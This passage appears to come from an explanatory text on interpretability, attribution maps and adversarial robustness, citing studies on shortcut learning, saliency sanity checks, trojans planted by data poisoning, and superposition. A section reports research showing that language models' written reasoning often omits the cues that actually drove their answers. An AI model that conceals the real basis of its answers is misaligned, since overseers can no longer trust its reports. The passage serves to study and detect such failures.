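The same calculation gives the college 20, and the two values add up to 50, the difference between 60 and 10. Ten inputs require 1,024 combinations. An image of 784 pixels has far too many combinations to test, so the software tests a sample of them or hides whole blocks of pixels at once.

The tests below also use several other methods. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through the network. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer that still retains spatial information, which produces a coarser map. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls, so it needs the network's scores but not its gradients.

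### The COVID-19 shortcuts

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way. Their 408 positive examples came from a public collection of X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites, and their 112,120 negative examples came from a single US hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

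Attribution maps suggested why. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues then trained another network to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones. This network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

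DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the classifiers used the markers by swapping the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. A marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and a marker typical of negative images lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the odds, which suggests that the networks relied on how the patient was positioned.

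DeGrave and colleagues concluded that hospitals should require explanations before they use such networks, pointing out that a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut that also works there. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, for example, a network that recognises sex can do better than chance at both. The maps helped by suggesting what to swap, but the fall in performance had already shown that something was wrong, and the swaps provided the proof. A radiologist comparing the two collections might have noticed the markers without the maps.

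### Maps that barely depend on the network

A map can look convincing even if it has little to do with what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues checked for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputing the maps. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM stayed nearly the same.

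The result for integrated gradients was mixed. In the map for one photograph of a bird, the outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. But the signs of the scores, which indicate whether each pixel counts for or against the answer, lost their relation to the original signs almost immediately. The outline survives partly because the formula multiplies by the pixel values. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background scores zero whatever the weights are, so the map has the shape of the digit.

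Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The maps from methods that failed these checks looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines in an image without using any information about the network.

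*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes part of this conclusion. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object because there is little else to highlight. The paper therefore uses images with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, as did plain gradients. Failing the original check is therefore not enough reason to discard a method. Passing it shows only that the map depends on what the network learned, which is a minimal requirement for a tool meant to find faults.

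### Shortcuts that the tester doesn't suspect

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations reveal shortcuts planted in the training data. One network estimated bone age from X-rays of hands. In its training data, every image of a child before puberty carried a hospital tag. Other networks learned from images in which one class had a striped pattern or a blurred background. The paper calls a network faulty if adding the shortcut to a new image produced the associated answer more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time.

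They then scored each map's visual similarity to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Identical images score 1, and unrelated images score close to 0.

| Method | Bone age, faulty network | Bone age, normal network | Dog breeds, faulty network | Dog breeds, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
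| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The faulty networks' maps highlighted the tag, but so did the maps of networks that ignored it. For dog breeds, the normal network's plain gradient map was closer to the ideal than the faulty network's. Someone who saw a highlighted tag could therefore easily have mistaken a normal network for a faulty one. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

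A tester who has no images with the tag is worse off, since a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the image. The faulty and normal networks did produce different maps of ordinary images, but a real tester usually has no normal copy of the network for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among participants who weren't warned about possible shortcuts, the median rating of the faulty classifier was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps may have created some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the classifier. The median was also 3 among warned participants who saw the maps.

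The median fell to 2 only when participants had been warned and saw results from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user must think of first.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to score explanation methods and argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts after all. For shortcuts without a location, such as blur, a tester can also examine the data directly. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each respond to a single property of an X-ray. If a classifier that responds only to sharpness can separate the COVID-19 images from the others, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that collection. This method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical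 professionals. It can find shortcuts that an attribution map has no obvious way to display, but it works only for properties that somebody thought to test, and it doesn't show whether a particular network uses them.

### Searching for planted faults

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared more methods on a larger set of faults. The researchers planted 12 "trojans" in a network that classifies ImageNet photographs by poisoning its training data. Each trojan makes the network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears in the image. A smiley-face sticker, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Some triggers were visual styles that covered the whole image, such as wood grain. Others were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which produced the answer "cicada" 30.8% of the time. Accuracy on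 clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test could easily have missed the faults.

Casper and colleagues first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a sticker, which is more help than a real tester would get. They measured how well each method's map matched the sticker's location and compared the results with those of an edge detector. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods somewhat beat the edge detector on average.

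They then tested feature synthesis, which generates images that make the network give a chosen answer, and so works without an example of the trigger. They divided 1,000 people into ten groups. Nine groups each saw images from a different method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. Everyone tried to pick the real trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People using any single method found the trigger no more than half the time, and none of the nine methods worked for the visual styles.

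Real faults are probably harder to find than planted ones, because a tester doesn't get a list of eight candidates and networks tend to learn planted faults unusually strongly. Still, the most successful methods came from research on adversarial attacks, and one of them also found faults that nobody had planted. It searches a large collection of ordinary pictures for ones that change the network's answer when pasted into another image. It found that pasting pictures of young children into an image of a tandem bicycle could make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label the bicycle a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the training data.

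### Why an attribution can mislead

Suppose two lenders use models that depend only on income. Both models score an applicant who earns £30,000 at 0.7 and the baseline, a person with no income, at 0.4. Integrated gradients therefore gives income an attribution of 0.3 in both models. But near £30,000, one model's score rises with income and the other's falls, so the applicant can't learn from the attribution whether earning more would help.

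*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output for the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

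The theorem considers any two ways in which a model's output might respond when one input changes slightly. If the models can be flexible enough, some of them respond in each way and yet have the same attribution. A rule that tries to distinguish the two kinds of model from the attribution alone therefore satisfies

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

where the two terms are its worst-case rates of correct answers for each kind. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, which is just as good.

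The theorem does not establish whether ordinary training produces the awkward models, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. They used attributions to predict whether increasing an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around each example, did much better on some tabular data sets. On images, every method was close to chance. However, the image experiments tested single pixels, so they do not show whether a map can indicate that a network uses a whole hospital tag.

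Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than $L$ per unit of change in an input, and the tester wants to detect a change of at least $c$ in the output when the input moves by up to $d$. After $n$ random queries, the guaranteed chance of detecting it is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2c}{Ld}\right)^n$$

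With $L = 1$, $c = 0.01$ and $d = 0.05$, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed rises quickly when several inputs can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. That many may still be practical for a tester who runs the network on their own computer, and the queries require only black-box access.

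### Clinicians and a biased model

Regulators have encouraged developers to provide explanations in the hope that users will notice a model's errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations have this effect in a randomized study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each of three diagnoses was. Some cases came with predictions from a standard model and others from a systematically biased one. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations.

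| What clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations appeared to recover about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, but that difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations could have helped a good deal or done some harm. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Maps that hid the bias therefore don't fully explain the clinicians' failure to recover.

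An auditor has some advantages over these clinicians. Jabbour and colleagues showed each participant only three cases with biased predictions, and the participants' job was to diagnose the patient. An auditor can examine hundreds of maps and look for a pattern.

### A language model's written reasoning

Language models can explain their answers in words, often by writing out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not describe how they actually reached the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by adding misleading cues to multiple-choice questions, such as worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cues.

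Turpin and colleagues also tested models for stereotyping. They used questions that described two people from different demographic groups and gave weak evidence about each, then swapped the evidence between the two people. A model that relied on the evidence should have changed its answer, but the models sometimes gave the stereotyped answer both times and cited whichever evidence supported it.

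*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports a similar test on newer models trained to reason at length. The researchers inserted hints into questions and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, mentioned it in 39%. More capable models have since replaced both, so these rates may be out of date.

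In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for biases that models don't mention in their reasoning. Their system uses a language model to propose attributes that might affect a decision, then runs a matched-pair test for each one. It reports a bias if the decisions differ significantly and the written reasoning doesn't cite the attribute as a justification. Across six models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), it found that race and gender affected decisions, as did less obvious attributes such as fluency in Spanish and formal writing. The evidence of bias comes from the decisions, so it doesn't depend on whether the written reasoning reflects how the model decided.

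Reading a model's reasoning can still be worthwhile, because if it cites an applicant's ethnicity as grounds for rejection, an auditor has good reason to investigate. Reasoning that never mentions ethnicity is much weaker evidence that the model ignored it. In one hiring study, models showed racial and gender bias without mentioning race or gender.

### The case for explanations

Explanations have exposed real shortcuts, especially when the inputs are named variables rather than pixels, because nobody has to interpret a heat map. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of hospital records. Closer inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. Predictions based on these visits could be accurate at that hospital but fail wherever priests visited at different times.

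Combining explanations from many predictions can also help. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends checking whether attributes such as age or race have unusually high importance across the data set, and whether the main contributors differ between correct and incorrect predictions. It also recommends using fairness metrics alongside the explanations. Auditors need both because other inputs can stand in for race, so a model can be biased even when race itself has low importance.

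Adversarially robust networks may also produce more useful maps. In *Secure Diagnostics*, Najafi, Pashanejad and colleagues (2025) adapted six ImageNet networks to detect fractures in X-rays and compared their maps with areas marked by a medical specialist. The maps of the more robust networks matched those areas better. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell from 93.48% to zero for the ordinary network, but only from 99.21% to 86.96% for the most robust one. These results are encouraging, but a map can match a doctor's expectations without accurately showing what the network used. If a network used a shortcut near the fracture, a map centred on the fracture could give false reassurance.

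*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field. Orgad and colleagues ask for concrete actions, evidence that the actions work, and comparisons with simpler methods that don't require looking inside a model. They also argue that explanations for users should improve people's performance on the task. They acknowledge that such evidence is missing for many lines of research. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who called the work insufficiently actionable.

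By this standard, the COVID-19 maps did well because they led to an experiment and to advice about collecting better data. The clinician study did not show that explanations helped when the model was biased. Practical usefulness is the right standard for an auditor, who has to decide about a particular system. Some researchers argue that it is a poor test for a young science because nobody can predict which discoveries will matter, and Orgad and colleagues accept that exploratory work has value.

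### What an auditor may infer from a map

Suppose the benefits agency's face matcher wrongly rejects 6% of genuine claimants in one group, and attribution maps for those rejections often highlight headscarves. The auditor then has reason to test whether headscarves affect the matcher. But the maps don't establish that headscarves caused the rejections, and they are even weaker evidence about the gap between groups, since maps for successful matches might highlight headscarves too.

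The auditor could mask the headscarf in 500 genuine pairs, then mask areas of the same size elsewhere. If false rejections fell from 30 to 10 with the headscarves masked, but only to 28 with the other areas masked, that would be good evidence that the matcher relies on headscarves. Masking creates unusual pictures, so the auditor should confirm the result by photographing volunteers with and without a headscarf. If the maps prompted this test and the result is negative, the auditor should abandon the explanation, however convincing the maps looked.

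A map that highlights only the face would not rule out a fault in the matcher, because it would look much the same whether the network used the shape of the face, the tone of the skin or the sharpness of the picture. Networks can recognise a patient's race from medical images in which doctors can't see it, so an auditor can't rely on spotting such information in a map.

Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that developers can deliberately build models for which popular methods produce misleading explanations. Auditors should therefore choose the images and compute the maps themselves. They should report the method and the baseline, and also the number of maps they examined, because anyone who looks through enough maps will find a few that highlight something suspicious.

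## Tracing adversarial vulnerability to a network's internal features

The weighted-sum arithmetic explains how many tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in a network's score, but not what those changes have to do with the task or why an image designed to fool one network often fools another. One proposed explanation is that networks learn to rely on patterns in photographs that predict the label but are easy to disturb. Another is that networks store so many overlapping features, an arrangement called superposition, that an attacker can trigger one feature by slightly changing many others.

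### Fragile patterns that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether adversarial changes contain real information about the label. For each photograph in the CIFAR-10 training set, they picked a target class, made a small change that caused an ordinarily trained network to answer with that class, and relabelled the photograph to match. For example, a photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a frog went into the new training set labelled "frog". To a person, the new set looks mislabelled.

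They then trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. They repeated the experiment on a version of ImageNet reduced to a few broad classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
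| Altered photographs, same wrong label for every member of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most surprising because if every dog in the training set has the label "frog", a network that learns what dogs look like will call a normal dog a frog. To get 43.7% right, the network must have learned something from the tiny changes that also helps it classify normal photographs.

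Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns useful, non-robust features. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is a number $f(x)$ computed from the image and scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

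Suppose a feature has an average agreement of 0.3 with the correct class, and an attacker can shift it by 0.5 on any image. Under attack, its average agreement falls to −0.2, so on average it points to the wrong class. A feature with an agreement of 0.8 that the attacker can shift by only 0.1 remains useful. Ordinary training rewards both features for their agreement on normal images and does not penalize the first for being fragile.

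In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from the data. They replaced each training image with an unrelated photograph, adjusting its pixels until it produced nearly the same activations as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these replacements produced a new network with good accuracy and some resistance to attack. When they built the replacements with an ordinary network instead, the new network had good accuracy but almost no resistance. Vulnerability therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

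Fragile features could also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with fixed wrong labels. Images made to fool the original network fooled the designs that had learned the most from this set most often.

### Replies and replications

The journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer et al., 2019) reports that commenters reproduced many of the experiments and that no replication failed. Two of those who replicated the results were initially sceptical.

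Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a flaw in the version with random labels. An attack that pushes a dog towards "frog" may slightly strengthen ordinary, visible signs of a frog, and a new network could learn from those. Goh trained a simple classifier using only ten robust features. Its accuracy on normal photographs was 23.5% after training on the random labels, but only 6.81%, worse than guessing, after training on the fixed wrong labels. The 63.3% result with random labels therefore overstates what fragile features contribute, while the 43.7% result with fixed labels is sounder.

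Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the images don't need to be altered. He briefly trained a network until it reached 63.1% on test images, then kept only the 18,768 training photographs it had got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these scored 49.7% on normal photographs. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels pass on information about the network that produced them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that this fits their original account. If the first network labels green pictures as frogs, for instance, the new network learns from those mistakes to associate green with frogs, which is often correct.

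The most important limitation came from *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), which attacked one network while penalising any change that also fooled ten others trained from different starting weights. The attacks fooled their target 98.6% of the time. On a newly trained network, they produced the intended wrong answer only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelling experiment with these images, the new network scored 2.5% on normal photographs, compared with 23.7% using PGD images at the same budget. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit a quirk of one network and contain no useful pattern for another network to learn.

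Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples in a task with no fragile features. The network had to tell almost entirely black images from almost entirely white ones, but 10% of the training labels were wrong. A simple brightness rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 were enough to make it misclassify images. The original team accepted that such cases exist but argued that fixing them would not be enough, because fragile features would remain.

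### Telling fragile features from quirks

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. For each network they attacked, they trained four more of the same design from different starting weights. They measured how much the attack changed the average output of those four networks, as a fraction of the usual difference in that output between real images from the two classes. A value near 1 suggests that the attack altered a pattern all the networks use, while a value near 0 suggests a quirk of the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

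For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 39.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 with a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255, the budget that the RobustBench leaderboard uses. Almost every successful attack on this network at 8/255 therefore exploited shared patterns. For an adversarially trained network, 36.6% of successful attacks scored below 0.1 at 8/255, and 3.5% did at 32/255.

The measure assumes that whatever the networks share is a predictive pattern in the data, but networks of the same design might also share a flaw. Nakkiran's experiment somewhat supports this assumption, since a new network trained on the images that failed to transfer learned almost nothing about normal photographs.

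The distinction affects which remedy will help. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of bugs at 3/255 from 39.6% to 16.2%, but robust accuracy at that budget rose only from 3.7% to 7.5%. The average change needed to alter a shared pattern stayed at about 3 levels out of 255, compared with 13 levels under adversarial training.

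Crawford and colleagues also re-examined the attempt to remove fragile features from the training images. At a perturbation size of 8/255, a network trained on the cleaned images had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Most of the successful attacks on the network trained on cleaned images used shared patterns. Engineers therefore can't expect to get a robust network by cleaning a data set once and then using ordinary training.

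### How interference adds up

Ilyas and colleagues describe patterns in images but not how a network stores them. The superposition account starts from the storage. Suppose each feature $i$ has a direction $v_i$ of length 1 in a layer's activations, and an input activates it with strength $a_i$. The activations are the sum of all the $a_i v_i$. When a later layer reads feature $j$ along its direction, it gets

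$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum on the right is interference from other features. It would be zero if all the directions were perpendicular, but a layer with 20 dimensions has room for only 20 perpendicular directions. If it stores more than 20 features, some of their directions must overlap.

Suppose 200 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1. A normal image might activate four of them with a strength of 0.5, which adds 4 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2 to the target. The network can learn to ignore this interference by setting a threshold of 0.3. An attacker who raises all 200 features by 0.05 adds 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1.0, which exceeds the threshold.

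If the attacker can control each feature separately, this route also requires a smaller total change than raising the target directly. The 200 changes have a combined L2 size of 0.05 × √200, or about 0.71, compared with 1.0 for the direct route. Because the 200 features may be unrelated to the target, the altered pixels can look like noise. Interference can also build up through the network, since false activations in one layer become inputs to the next.

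### Experiments on a toy network

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) tested this idea on small artificial networks and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended the experiment and also ran it in reverse. Their network receives 100 numbers, each representing one feature, compresses them into 20 and tries to reconstruct the original 100:

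$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If every feature is always present, extra features interfere constantly, so the network does better to store few. The network can store many more if each feature is usually absent, because two overlapping features then rarely appear together. Gorton and Lewis could therefore control superposition by changing how often features appeared. They trained 30 networks, from one in which every feature was always present to one in which each was present 10% of the time.

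They measured superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by 20, the number of dimensions. A fully stored feature adds about 1 to that sum, so a network that stores 60 features has 3 per dimension. The attack changed each input by up to 10% of the average input's L2 norm to make the reconstruction as bad as possible. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for the attack from the 2022 work. The exception was a dip in vulnerability when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, where one feature can only lower the other's reading.

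Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse effect, whether making a network robust reduces superposition, by training new networks on an equal mix of normal and attacked inputs. These networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair they compared in detail, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. In the first experiment, changing how often features appeared had also changed the test inputs. This experiment avoids that objection because the ordinary and robust networks learned from the same kind of data. However, the robust networks often resisted attack better than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features must matter as well as their number.

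### The test on ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis could run only half of this programme on a real image network. In the toy network, they knew the true features and could vary superposition by varying the data. Nobody knows the true features of ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, or how to change its superposition without changing anything else. So they compared versions of ResNet18 with different amounts of adversarial training and looked for signs that superposition had changed.

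Gorton and Lewis used the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder as a sign of how many features a layer packs in. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. If a layer packs in more features, a fixed number of dictionary entries should reconstruct it less accurately. Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18 trained on ImageNet against L2 attacks of size 0, 1, 3 and 5, and allowed the autoencoders 8, 16 or 32 features per input. At each setting, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately.

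Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another explanation, but adversarial training might have made the activations vary along fewer directions. Almost any compression method would then reconstruct them better, however much the features overlapped. Even if the autoencoder error does track superposition, the experiment shows only that adversarial training reduces superposition. Reducing it by other means might not make ResNet18 more robust.

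They also counted active autoencoder features. At the last stage of the network, normal images activated 126 on average and PGD images 351, as one would expect if attacks work through many features at once. Images from the one-step FGSM attack activated only 128, which Gorton and Lewis attribute to PGD being stronger. (The paper lists layer widths of up to 2,048, although ResNet18's last stage has 512, so it misreports either the network or the widths.)

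*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found a less consistent pattern, using a measure of superposition also based on sparse autoencoders. Adversarial training reduced the number of features when the task was demanding for the size of the network, but increased it when the task was easy. If superposition were always the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should have reduced superposition in both cases.

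### Predicting an attack from overlapping classes

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided the need for a proxy by studying the last layer of a classifier. There, each class $c$ has a direction $w_c$ that anyone with the weights can read off, and its score is $w_c \cdot h$. An attack that turns class $s$ into class $t$ should move the activations along $w_t - w_s$, which changes the score of every other class in proportion to

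$$w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

Suppose an attack makes a network classify a truck as a car. If the "ship" direction overlaps "car" by 0.6 and "truck" by 0.2, the ship score should rise in proportion to the difference, 0.4. If the "horse" direction overlaps "car" by −0.3 and "truck" by 0.1, the horse score should fall by the same amount.

Stevinson and colleagues varied the overlap by passing the activations of image classifiers through a narrow layer just before the last one. On CIFAR-10, with ten classes compressed into two dimensions, the predicted effects on the other eight classes had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual attacks, compared with 0.16 in ten dimensions. Nobody would deploy the two-dimensional network, since its accuracy on ordinary images was 58.7%, against 89.3% with ten dimensions. But a similar effect appeared without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a common setting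 that keeps weights small, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues had more control with synthetic data. When a network had enough dimensions to keep every class separate, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. They also found an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. Only 5% of attacks transferred when the features in the data were independent, because different networks arranged them differently, but 98% did when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into almost the same arrangement. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary for it.

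### Which features adversarial training discards

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up its fragile features, leaving fewer to store and so less superposition. Elimadi tested this on the same toy network, but with 30 strong features (values up to 6) and 70 weak ones (values up to 0.2). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at each of four levels of sparsity, while the ordinary network dropped none at the two highest levels.

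The exact match is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment's design makes such a result likely. The attacker's budget is 10% of the average input size, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 with these settings. That is about five to seven times the largest value a weak feature can take. The attacker can therefore erase or imitate any weak feature, so a network trained against this attack gains little by storing weak features. These features also differ from those that Ilyas and colleagues described, because the experiment has no classes for them to predict. The experiment shows that the proposed chain of causes can occur, but not that it explains the ResNet18 result.

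### Whether the accounts conflict

The two accounts are mostly compatible, because one concerns the patterns in images and the other how a network stores them. A network could learn fragile patterns and also store them in overlapping directions. But the accounts have different implications for a much wider network that learned the same features and stored each one separately. That network would be much more robust if interference is the main cause of vulnerability, but it would remain vulnerable if fragile patterns are the main cause, because an attacker could still change them directly.

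The synthetic experiment by Stevinson and colleagues supports the interference account, but its data contained no fragile patterns. In the network without overlap, any change to an input that changed the network's answer also changed the correct answer. Running the same test on photographs would require a way to remove superposition from a real network without removing features. Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that interference could also explain the mislabelling experiment, because the altered images would contain combinations of useful features that a new network could learn from.

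The fragile-pattern explanation has better direct evidence for ordinary image classifiers, since the mislabelling experiment used real photographs and other researchers reproduced it. Superposition clearly causes vulnerability in toy networks and probably contributes to it in networks with many classes and few dimensions. Memorising wrong labels was enough to cause the vulnerability on Nakkiran's black and white images, so neither explanation is needed there.

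### Using the accounts to diagnose a failure

Suppose an engineer at the benefits agency finds an altered photograph that its face matcher wrongly accepts. Work by Crawford and colleagues suggests a simple check: crop, flip or slightly rotate the photograph and see whether the false match remains. In their experiments, such changes restored the original answer for about 86% of images designed not to transfer, while ordinary PGD images kept the wrong answer about 95% of the time. If the false match disappears, a quirk is the likelier cause, and smoother training may help. If it remains, the matcher probably relies on a fragile pattern, and adversarial training is the better-supported remedy.

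This check does not identify the pattern. An engineer can use the formula from Stevinson and colleagues to predict which other classes an attack will disturb, but not which images will fail or how small a change is enough. Another of their synthetic experiments comes closest to a targeted repair. They forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. To do this, a designer would need to know in advance which class to protect and find room for a separate direction.

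### Whether robust networks are easier to understand

If a network relies on patterns that people can't see, an accurate explanation of its answers will not make sense to people. Ilyas and colleagues therefore argued that robustness and interpretability have to come from training, not from a better explanation method applied afterwards. On fracture X-rays, robust networks' attribution maps match doctors' markings more closely than those of non-robust networks, which is consistent with this argument. But a clearer map does not necessarily mean that the computation behind it is simpler.

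In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) gave copies of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the same further training, with or without attacks on the numbers that represent each word. The models then completed sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. Both the ordinary model and the robust model, which was trained with attacks, chose the right recipient more than 99% of the time. A sparse autoencoder had 2.65% less error on the robust model, and 26% fewer of its features were active during the task (1,196 compared with 1,612).

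Elimadi next looked for the set of internal connections, or circuit, that produced the answer. He kept some connections at their normal values and gave the rest the values they had when the two names were swapped. Let $Y$ be the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{Y_{\text{circuit}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}{Y_{\text{normal}} - Y_{\text{swapped}}}$$

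If $Y$ is 3 normally, −3 with the names swapped and 2.4 for the circuit, its faithfulness is 5.4/6, or 90%.

| Faithfulness required | Connections needed, ordinary model | Connections needed, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

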